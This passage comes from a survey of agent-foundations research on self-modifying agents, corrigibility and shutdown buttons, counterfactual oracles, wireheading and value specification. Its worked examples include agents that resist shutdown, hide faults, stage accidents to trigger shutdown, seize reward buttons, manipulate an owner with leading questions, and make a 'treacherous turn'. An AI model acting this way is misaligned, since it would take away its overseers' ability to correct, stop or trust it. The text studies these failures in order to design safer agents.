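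UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to the present observation and must treat its other responses as uncertain. Theorem 2 shows that it has no strict preference for modifying itself, under the same fairness assumption and an assumption about coordination. The coordination assumption is that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each response in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent as its own response. This excludes cases like the game with the red and green buttons, in which UDT 1.0 can choose the worse colour.

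The proof supposes that the agent strictly prefers some self-modification. Fairness implies that the policy that behaves identically without self-modification is equally good overall. The coordination assumption then implies that the response this policy recommends must look at least as good as the self-modification, which contradicts the supposition. Demski and colleagues object that their own theorem nearly assumes its conclusion. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

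Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 but has the agent reason about how it makes decisions. It uses five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response cannot itself be a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as pretending to do so, given that it would respond in the new way anyway.
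- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent considers the best pair of responses to two observations. It expects to do at least as well when it knows only that the second response will be the one its calculation selects as when it knows exactly which response that is.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response it would choose for the second observation by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
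- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what UDT 1.0 will choose.

Suppose that in the morning the delivery robot can install a rule that forces it to take the long road in the evening. The proof compares installing this rule with leaving the evening's choice open.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, soldering in the rule is worth the same as pretending to, given that the robot will take the long road in the evening.
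2. Pretending is one of the robot's ordinary actions in the morning. Its value is therefore no higher than that of the best ordinary action, given that the robot takes the long road.
3. That value in turn is no higher than the value of the best combination of an ordinary action in the morning and any response in the evening.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot expects at least as much if it knows only that its evening response will be the one that the joint calculation selects.
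5. By Action Coordination, that response is the one the robot would select when it considers the evening by itself.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot is already certain that it will choose its evening response in this way, so the condition tells it nothing new. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action in the morning.

Soldering in the rule is therefore no better than the best action that leaves the robot unmodified. The robot can conclude this without knowing which road it will take, so its reasoning satisfies the Vingean principle.

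But step 4 requires the robot to know how good its choice will be. Suppose the best combination includes the long road and is worth 6 points. A robot unsure of its own arithmetic might expect only 5.5 from "whatever I work out this evening", and would then prefer to solder in the long road. Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this robot by requiring it to expect at least 6. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The result for logical inductors needs a similar assumption, that the agent expects the same utility from acting in the abstract as from the particular action it selects.

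The proof also relies on the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which the theorem does not construct. Demski and colleagues present all three results as sketches and want to replace the strongest assumptions with an account of how an agent reasons before it has finished calculating.

Demski and colleagues start from logical induction. UDT needs a probability for each possible observation, which here is the agent's whole state of belief, but a logical inductor gives probabilities to only finitely many sentences at any one time. A sentence that lists all these probabilities is far longer than any sentence on the list, so the inductor has no probability for it yet. In unpublished work, Eisenstat added rules for such long sentences that let us treat the inductor's changes of belief as ordinary updates on observations. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further rules would let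 UDT 1.0 work in this setting. Under one of these, which Martín Soto proposed, an agent that believes a claim about all numbers should believe it to the same extent about each particular number. Demski and colleagues have not yet proved a tiling theorem for such an agent.

### Safety proofs and trial and error

Demanding a safety proof for every change does not remove the problem, because the parent agent already demands one. The Löbian obstacle is that this agent rejects changes that are plainly safe. An engineer can approve them because she believes that PA proves only true statements, a claim PA itself cannot prove. In effect, she uses T₁ to approve an agent that uses T₀. This works as long as she checks every change herself. If she leaves the next change to the agent, it has only T₀ and meets the same obstacle.

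Another suggestion is that the parent check only that its successor follows the same rule, without proving that the rule leads to good results. It can do this by reading the successor's program. This may be enough for some goals. For example, if every agent in the chain proves that its own next step will not start a fire, and requires its successor to do the same, an outside observer who trusts PA can conclude that no step will start one.

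For other goals, the suggestion brings back the procrastination paradox. An agent that may wait whenever its successor follows the same rule can wait every day, because tomorrow's agent will always follow that rule. Checking only for the same rule would also stop the agent from adopting a better proof system or a very different design. Fallenstein and Soares wanted their agents to be able to consider such changes because a self-improving AI might, for example, spread itself over many computers and no longer resemble the original agent.

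A more basic objection is that real systems can improve themselves without proofs. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code to do better on programming tasks. The system keeps a growing archive of agents, and its changes include better editing tools and a record of what it has tried and why it failed. Despite its name, it doesn't require a proof that a rewrite is useful, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't stop it.

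Fallenstein and Soares conceded in 2014 that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defended it for reasoning about source code. They expected a self-improving AI to use formal logic whenever it needed very high confidence that its next version would have some property. A higher score on programming tasks does not show whether the new version has kept other properties, such as a readiness to let people stop it.

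Trial and error also works best for changes that an agent can undo. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time some of the consequences are still to come. They therefore expect even the most realistic tiling theorems, especially those for agents that learn, to place some limits on self-modification.

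## The shutdown button and the unread oracle: safety by means of counterfactuals

An agent that tiles keeps its goal even if its makers wrote the goal down wrongly. They would then want to stop or change it, but most goals give an agent a reason to resist, because it would achieve less of its present goal if someone replaced it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build an agent that has no such motive. They called an agent corrigible if it does at least the following:

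- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new agents.

Soares and colleagues argued that penalising deception in the agent's utility function would not stop the agent from gaining by misleading its programmers, so it would look for methods that the definition of deception had missed. They compared the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster to stop its heating coil from burning the bread.

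They also thought that making the agent uncertain about its goal was not enough. Suppose it has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and doesn't know what produces that satisfaction. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

### Two utility functions and a button

Soares and colleagues studied a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes one action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action. The programmers have written a utility function Uₙ for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, Uₛ, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single function U that meets five requirements:

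1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds successors and subsystems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises Uₙ.

The obvious method is to use Uₛ after a press and Uₙ if there is none. Suppose the agent has these options for its first action:

| First action | Chance of a press | Uₙ if there is no press |
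|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 10 |
| Hide a fault from the programmers | 10% | 9 |
| Stage an alarming accident | 90% | 9 |

If shutting down is worth 0, working normally has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and hiding the fault has one of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent hides the fault. If shutting down is worth 20, working normally has an expected utility of 15 and staging the accident has one of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent stages the accident.

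A shutdown value of 10 happens to work here, but only while the agent's normal work keeps the same value. If that work became worth 100, or 99 after hiding the fault, hiding the fault would again be better, with an expected value of 90.1 compared with 55 for not hiding it.

### The compensating term

Stuart Armstrong had already suggested a remedy in *Utility indifference* (2010), which imagines a guard ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that planned to defect would first try to take control of the explosives or the guard. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would probably leave both alone, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. The designers could give the AI this indifference without understanding the rest of its goal.

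Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to the button:

U = Uₙ if there is no press
U = Uₛ + f(a) if there is a press
f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press; a] − E[Uₛ | press; a]

Here a is the first action and E is the expected value. After a press, f(a) adds the value the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down.

If shutting down is worth 0, f is 10 for working normally and 9 for each of the other actions. The expected utilities are now

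work normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10
hide the fault: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (0 + 9) = 9
stage the accident: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (0 + 9) = 9

The chance of a press no longer matters, so the agent won't give up any utility to change it. If shutting down were worth 20, f would be −10, −11 and −11, and the totals would be the same. The agent still shuts down after a press. By then f(a) is a fixed number, the same for every possible second action, so the agent chooses between them by Uₛ alone.

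### What the compensation spoils

The term also compensates the agent for losing its ability to shut down. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery. In normal operation, a version that stops the machines when the programmers press the button is worth 9, and a version without this feature is worth 10. If the programmers press the button and the machines keep running, Uₛ is −1,000. For the version without the feature, f is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent still gets 10 after a press. It therefore writes the version without the feature, however low Uₛ is after a press.

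The agent likewise won't give up any utility to pass the shutdown behaviour on to a successor. It therefore fails a requirement in Arbital's *Utility indifference* that an AI able to modify itself should want to keep the switch and its effect. Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it accepts bad gambles.

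The other failure comes from conditioning on "no press". Before it observes the button, the agent behaves exactly like a Uₙ-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button. Suppose Uₙ gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Given that there is no press, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

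An agent that couldn't reach its own shutdown button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it received bad news, so that the programmers would press the button. If the programmers tended to shut the agent down after what it considered very good news, it would have an incentive to change that tendency.

Soares and colleagues compared this to evidential decision theory, which critics accuse of managing the news, and suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help. If the agent imagined someone holding the button up, the coin would still land tails half the time and the arm would add nothing. This approach requires an account of counterfactuals that an agent can apply to its world. They thought the problem with successors would be harder to fix, because the compensation causes it.

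Armstrong had noticed another difficulty in 2010. If the agent becomes certain of the event's outcome in advance, the term divides zero by zero, like the delivery robot's value for a road it knows it will not take. He recommended using a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant, whereas the probability that a programmer presses a button may not.

### Preferences about when to stop

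In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that apply to more kinds of agent than expected-utility maximisers. Under the conditions of the first theorem, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

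The second theorem implies that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long life, and prefers more facts in a life of a given length. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to that long life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. The third theorem implies that a patient agent will sometimes accept worse results early on to control the button later, and that it will give up more the more patient it is.

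The second and third theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete. This means that if it has no preference between two options, any improvement to one will make it prefer that one. People often don't behave like this. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they like mint better with chips.

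Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Between lives of different lengths, the agent has no preference, however much better one of them is, and it chooses at random. It might seem that the agent would also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent never completely rules out any length of life, so its real choices are between gambles that can each lead to any length. In his example, an agent wants only to make paperclips:

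| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |

Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing yields 1.2, so an agent that maximises the average resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better in both columns, so it always allows shutdown, even though its makers intended a different goal. Thornley compares this agent to a customer who likes every flavour equally and therefore won't bribe the ice-cream seller to rig the wheel that picks one.

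The proof covers only cases in which the agent has to give something up to resist. Another concern is that an agent with incomplete preferences could swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. This might give it a reason to complete its preferences, which would remove the safeguard. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible for an agent to do so.

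### Objections and other proposals

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this indifference makes agents less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose the game's length almost at random, however many extra coins a longer game offered, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for that length.

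Thorstad compares their reasoning to a bad argument against paying taxes, which is that you should keep the money because you would rather have it whether or not you end up in jail. The argument is bad because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had discussed a similar comparison. The argument fails for the taxpayer because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, whereas Thornley's agent has no preference between lives of different lengths. That lack of preference makes the agent's choices consistent, but the agent still loses the coins.

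Thorstad also doubts that the first theorem supports fears of a catastrophe. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares at all about what people want may respond to it, as a dog may drop food it wants when its owner asks. Thornley thinks it is hard to train an aversion to tampering that is general and strong enough to rely on, partly because the concept of tampering is complex. Thorstad accepts that full alignment may be hard, but says it is a much stronger claim that an agent would cause a catastrophe despite emphatic warnings not to.

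Thorstad's reply depends on the agent caring about human preferences, as does the off-switch game of 2017. In that model, an AI accepts shutdown if it tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that such an AI may still avoid shutdown if it and the person have different information, even when the person is rational and both have the same payoffs. Some obvious remedies can make the problem worse. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the aim of maximising a person's utility, and offers a method that can modify any goal.

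Other recent papers give up different parts of the standard model. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the negative results of Soares and colleagues to agents with only partial information. In its model, shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever, some states that people consider catastrophic give a small positive reward, and tampering with the reward gives more than twice the best ordinary reward. An agent that simply maximises expected reward is therefore not corrigible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game in which a person sends a machine her preferences and a shutdown instruction. The machine can override the instruction by blocking or causing the shutdown. The paper combines the machine's uncertainty about her preferences with the incomplete preferences that Thornley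 recommends.

In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose instead to give the AI the goal of being shut down. If it learned how to escape human control, it would turn itself off rather than harm anyone. Their proposal drops the third requirement of Soares and colleagues, who had warned that an agent with this goal might threaten or harm people to make them press the button. Goldstein and Robinson consider this danger less serious.

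### A forecast that makes itself true

An agent that acts in the world can tamper with its shutdown button. One proposed precaution is to build an AI that only answers questions, which this literature calls an oracle. (The term is unrelated to the halting and reflective oracles of computation theory.) But people act on the answers, so an oracle can still affect the world.

Suppose a bank's customers read an oracle's forecast of how many of them will withdraw their savings this month. If the forecast is below 30 per cent, they stay calm, and either 3 or 7 per cent withdraw, with equal probability. If it is 30 per cent or more, they panic and all of them withdraw. This gives two fixed points, 5 per cent and 100 per cent, which are forecasts that come true on average when the oracle announces them.

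If the oracle's penalty is the square of its error, a forecast of 5 incurs a penalty of 4, because the true figure is always 2 points away, while a forecast of 100 incurs none. The oracle therefore minimizes its penalty by predicting the bank run and so causing it, although it is scored only on accuracy.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle and that it would get the highest possible reward for this. Their "counterfactual oracle" removes the incentive to give that answer. After the oracle has answered, a random device occasionally erases the answer. Then nobody reads it, and an automatic system waits for the real result and scores the oracle. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down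 before anyone sees the answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value and o is the answer. S is a proper scoring rule, a rule that gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting its true expectation, such as −(F − o)². The best answer is then E[F | erasure], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

In the bank example, an unread forecast can't cause a panic, so the true figure after an erasure is 3 or 7. The average penalty is 4 for a forecast of 5 and about 9,000 for a forecast of 100, so the oracle answers 5. If people read this answer, the bank stays open.

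Like the agent with the coin, the oracle calculates as if a certain event will happen. But the coin agent could arrange for a button press to coincide with bad luck. The oracle cannot use its condition to manage the news in this way, because the random device erases answers regardless of what they contain or how the bank is doing.

The oracle's drawback is that its answers describe a world in which nobody has read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the real profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the oracle should answer 6, but if people read that answer, the real profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for answers that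 were erased before anyone read them, but not for the ones people read.

The oracle also learns only from erasures. If erasures happen 1 per cent of the time, 99 per cent of its answers provide no feedback, and its users never see the other 1 per cent. The questions must have results that an automatic system can measure. To learn whether a medical treatment works, someone would have to try the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the oracle's advice.

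People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could foresee this and predict what will happen once people have read the second one's answer, which might again be self-fulfilling. The design also relies on the oracle being unable to manipulate the scoring system and caring only about its reward for the current question.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) changes the design so that erasures happen only in the "planning world", a model in which the system works out its answer. Users therefore don't have to lose any answers. According to the paper, a forecast of a danger should usually prove false, because people should read it and prevent the harm. A counterfactual oracle suits such warnings because it predicts what will happen if nobody receives them.

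Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but people do read its answers, so recommending a company could still raise its share price.

### Predictors that affect what they predict

Economists discussed such forecasts long before AI was a concern. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct public predictions were impossible, because people would react to them. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public prediction can exist. But there may be several such predictions, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that a predictor can, at least in principle, reduce its penalty by choosing among them.

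A predictor may also have reason to avoid a fixed point, which is a forecast that is correct once announced. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even if exactly one exists. Suppose that announcing a probability p that a shop will fail makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The only fixed point is 50 per cent, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 100 per cent makes the true probability 90 per cent, and a forecast of 0 makes it 10 per cent. Both have an expected squared error of only 0.1 because they make the result more certain. The predictor therefore scores better by giving a false forecast, and it has no reason to prefer the one that helps the shop.

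The training method can change this. The 2023 paper finds that several methods, including repeated retraining on the results of earlier forecasts, lead to fixed points or near them. But in the bank example, the panic is also a fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. If each predictor is scored on how much it beats the other, neither gains from making the world easier for both to predict.

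*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* has the oracle report a set of values instead of a single number. The set always contains at least one value, and it reduces to the ordinary single estimate if the forecast has no effect on the result. One version treats all self-fulfilling values alike, so the bank's oracle could not favour the panic for being easier to predict. However, it is hard to design a proper scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts of this kind.

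## Goals defined by human judgement or by the agent's model of the world

A shutdown button or a counterfactual oracle limits the harm a badly written goal can do, but neither supplies a good goal. People cannot write down everything they value, and an agent that understands how it is built may find ways to score well that its makers did not foresee.

### Seizing the reward

Whoever controls the reward signal sets AIXI's goal. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like, hoping that it will work out what they want. But AIXI maximises reward, and it can get more by taking control of the button.

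Suppose the delivery robot gets 1 point whenever its owner presses a button, and she presses it for each parcel delivered. The robot has 1,000 minutes left and delivers a parcel every 10 minutes, so working is worth 100 points. It could instead spend 50 minutes getting hold of the button and then press it once a minute, for 950 points. If the attempt fails, the owner switches the robot off and it gets nothing. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected value is 950p points, which is more than working is worth when p is above about 10.5 per cent.

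Wireheading is when an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task it was meant to be rewarded for. A robot that gives itself a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at this keeps delivering parcels, and its owner cannot tell it from one whose goal is to deliver them. If it later becomes more capable, it may suddenly stop delivering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a change a "treacherous turn".

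The makers could build the button into the robot as a sealed box that issues rewards, and the box could even be intelligent and punish tampering. But a robot that understood this would still gain by controlling the box, so the box would have to outwit the robot every time.

### Judging the future by the present goal

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that maximising reward does not match human goals. Dewey's alternative is an observation-utility agent, which has a utility function U and uses it to score the futures it imagines. The two kinds of agent choose the action a that maximises

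reward agent: Σ(h) P(h | a) × (total reward in h)
observation-utility agent: Σ(h) P(h | a) × U(h),

where h is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations.

If U gives 1 point for each delivered parcel, working is still worth 100. Seizing the button is worth 0, however likely it is to succeed, because the robot delivers no parcels while it presses. The robot also has no reason to replace U with a function that is easier to satisfy, because it judges that plan by the current U. Demski and Garrabrant note that a reward-maximising agent works against one safeguard after another, but that this problem disappears when the designer switches to an observation-utility agent.

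The designer still has to specify U. Dewey suggested that the agent could learn it, starting with probabilities for many possible utility functions and changing them as it observes people. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that such an agent weights each possible future by its probability, then scores it with the utility functions that would be likely if that future came about:

Σ(h) P(h | a) × Σ(U) P(U | h) × U(h).

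This can bring back a motive to tamper. Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want parcels left on doorsteps, which would earn it 10 points, or handed over in person, which would earn it 6. Asking her a neutral question is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 points on average. Asking a leading question that would make her say "doorsteps" nine times in ten is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, if the robot's rule treats any answer as final. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when this problem arises for some types of agents and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

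The robot would gain nothing from asking the leading question if it understood that her answer was poor evidence of what she wanted. But this understanding would not prevent manipulation if the robot could actually change what she wanted. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that had correctly learned to satisfy people's wishes might give the drug to everyone, because their new wishes would be easy to satisfy.

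They describe the general task as finding "stable pointers to value", which are ways to refer to what people value without giving the agent a reason to alter it. One partial remedy, from 2017 work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, is to get feedback about a situation from outside it. With this remedy, if the robot seizes the button, its own presses don't count as evidence that seizing it was good.

Another difficulty is that a history contains only actions and observations, so what happened to the parcels has to be inferred from camera pictures. If U gave a high score to any picture of parcels on doorsteps, the robot could get that score by hanging a photograph in front of its camera. To count real parcels, U needs a model of the world that includes parcels.

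### Diamonds and a change of physics

The standard example is an AI that has to make as much diamond as possible. Its makers give it a model of physics in which atoms are the basic objects, and define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no object labelled "carbon atom". If nothing in the new model counts as carbon under the AI's utility function U, every plan scores 0 and the AI has no reason to prefer one to another.

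The makers could redefine carbon as an atom with six protons in its nucleus. They would have to decide whether unusually heavy carbon counts, and would face the same problem when the AI revised its model of protons. They would also have to understand the new model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) points out that programmers can understand a model they designed, but perhaps not one that an agent has learned from experience.

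De Blanc calls the agent's model its ontology, and he calls it an ontological crisis when a change in the model makes a goal lose its meaning. An agent whose goal refers only to its own inputs, as AIXI's does, never has an ontological crisis, because its inputs stay the same when its model of physics changes. But an agent can satisfy such a goal by controlling its inputs. De Blanc wanted the goal to refer to the outside world, and looked for a systematic way to translate it into the new model.

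His method finds a function φ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. A similar function translates in the opposite direction. The method tests a pair of functions by translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and both models should predict similar observations. A program adjusts the two functions to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

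De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

| New location | Old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
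| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a probability of about ½ |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other location has 0, as one would hope. This case is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If its goal had been to stand in old location 2, new location 2 would have a utility of 1 and new location 3, in the middle, would have about ½. It is unclear whether standing there should count as half a success.

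De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped others would find better ones. Armstrong later worked on a related problem, which he calls concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, includes the example of mass. Classical physics has one kind of mass, but special relativity allows two definitions, one in which mass grows with speed and one in which it doesn't. They agree for slow objects, so experience of slow objects cannot show which one a goal about "mass" should refer to.

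Each hypothesis in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* combines a set of physical states with beliefs about how those states relate to computations. One commenter was unsure how this helps translate a goal, because the scores of outcomes did not seem to depend on the physical states.

People's values survive such changes quite well. For example, jewellers still valued diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because human values concern high-level things, such as tables and chairs, and our picture of these stays much the same when our understanding of the underlying physics changes. They do not know what should happen to values if the high-level picture itself changes radically.

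### What people would want if they knew more

Other researchers tried to define the goal through people's judgement, so that nobody would have to list what is valuable. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these wishes agree.

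Arbital's *Object-level vs. indirect goals* contrasts object-level goals like "eat apples", which one can check directly against the world, with indirect goals like "observe Alice, model what she wants, then do that". The wishes that matter may differ from the ones people have now. For example, someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies.

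Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reviewed evidence from philosophy, psychology and neuroscience that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommended theories that define what is good as what people would prefer under better conditions.

One objection is that a programmer who makes the AI follow everyone's wishes is still imposing a personal preference, and so is no less selfish than one who uses it to become ruler of the Earth. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* replies that someone who seizes power is plainly acting like a jerk, and that a programmer can still look for the least jerkish option.

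Specifying how the extrapolation works is harder. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart* argues that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and competition for status, and that some people may want to protect their views from further reflection. An AI would have to decide whether to respect that wish or extrapolate their views anyway. Yudkowsky's description gives no formula for making this decision, or for combining the wishes of people who still disagree.

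### Christiano's definition

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal mathematically precise. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for leaving the content of a goal to some process of judgement. Christiano's construction runs roughly as follows:

1. Put a person in a closed environment, or "box", and record what they perceive and how they respond.
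2. Take the simplest program that produces the recorded responses from the recorded perceptions. This is the model of the person.
3. Define a hypothetical setting in which the modelled person has an enormously powerful computer and can think for as long as necessary, perhaps for centuries.
4. Define U as the number that this process finally outputs.
5. Build an AI that acts to make U as large as possible.

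Steps 3 and 4 define U without anyone running them, just as a formula can define a number that nobody has calculated. The modelled person might make U depend on what the AI does by using the powerful computer to simulate possible worlds, including one like ours with the AI in it, and scoring what happens there.

The AI cannot seize a button or drug the person to raise U, because the person whose verdict counts exists only in the definition. The goal also doesn't refer to atoms, so a revision of physics would leave the definition unchanged. A designer who used this goal would still need to solve several known problems in agent foundations.

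### Estimating a computation nobody can run

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but far too large to count. Mathematicians can estimate this number very accurately using a theorem about how primes thin out, but no such theorem exists for a person's conclusions after centuries of thought. An agent needs to assign probabilities to the possible results of a computation it cannot finish, which is the problem of logical uncertainty.

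Defenders reply that the AI can act sensibly without an accurate estimate. In the discussion thread *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano says one should use a rough description of a person only to define an instruction like "do whatever it is that people want". Often the sensible response is to ask people when the time comes. An AI could make a good guess that the modelled person would approve of asking without knowing anything else that person would conclude.

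The AI also has to compare actions. Since U takes no input, its value is a mathematical fact. Suppose the AI believes that U would be 0.9 if it asked people first and 0.2 if it did not. It will do only one of these, so the other belief is a logical counterfactual. Pearl's causal method cannot replace logical counterfactuals here, because no chain of physical causes leads from the action to the definition of U, so every action would get the same U.

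Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* proposes leaving this question to idealised reflection too. The designers would not have to find the correct decision theory or define the expected utility of an action, because the AI could work out what people would eventually decide "expected utility" means. The AI would still need some way to choose actions while it worked this out.

### Finding a person in a mathematical definition

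Step 2 assumes that the simplest program matching the record is a model of the person. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already shown why this assumption might fail. If the universe follows simple laws, a program could match the record by simulating the whole universe and specifying the person's location in it. If the laws take 10,000 bits, the location takes 1,000 bits, and a direct description of the brain takes a million billion, the program that simulates the universe is far shorter. But it describes a person sitting in the box, and may give no usable way to move them into the hypothetical setting.

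Another objection is that minds are fragile, so a small error in the model would produce nonsense. Christiano answers that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because observations of the person quickly rule out a model that predicts nonsense. He compares the mind to a computer, which stops working if someone flips random bits in its memory. That doesn't make the computer hard to predict, unless one expects the bits to flip.

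The 2023 blog post focuses more on the choices a designer would face even with a good model. One is whether to include hunger. Hunger makes people less generous and worse at thinking, which is a reason to leave it out, but knowing what it is like may be part of what makes people care about one another. The designer must also choose the person and how long they think. The post argues that such choices would hide ethical decisions inside technical ones, and that an AI that strongly optimised a slightly wrong U could produce something very different from what people want. Christiano proposed letting the person think until their conclusions could be expected to settle, which did not require him to know the conclusions in advance.

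### Other agents' influence on the goal

If the simplest matching program can be a simulated universe, it can also be a simulation inside another universe. Christiano's 2011 essay considers an agent with far greater resources that simulates the person and controls what they experience. If the definition picked out that simulation, the agent could decide what "the person" outputs and so choose the AI's goal. The agent might run the simulation for that purpose, and the real person would notice nothing wrong.

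The AI might also influence the definition. One commenter feared that it would act to make the hypothetical person output an easily satisfied goal. This could happen if the person used the powerful computer to simulate the AI, because their conclusions would then depend on what the AI did. Another commenter replied that the person should first decide what is good without looking at the AI. But the person, or something they design, must eventually take the AI's behaviour into account, since U would otherwise not depend on it. A defender of the proposal suggested that the person could first work out how to do so safely.

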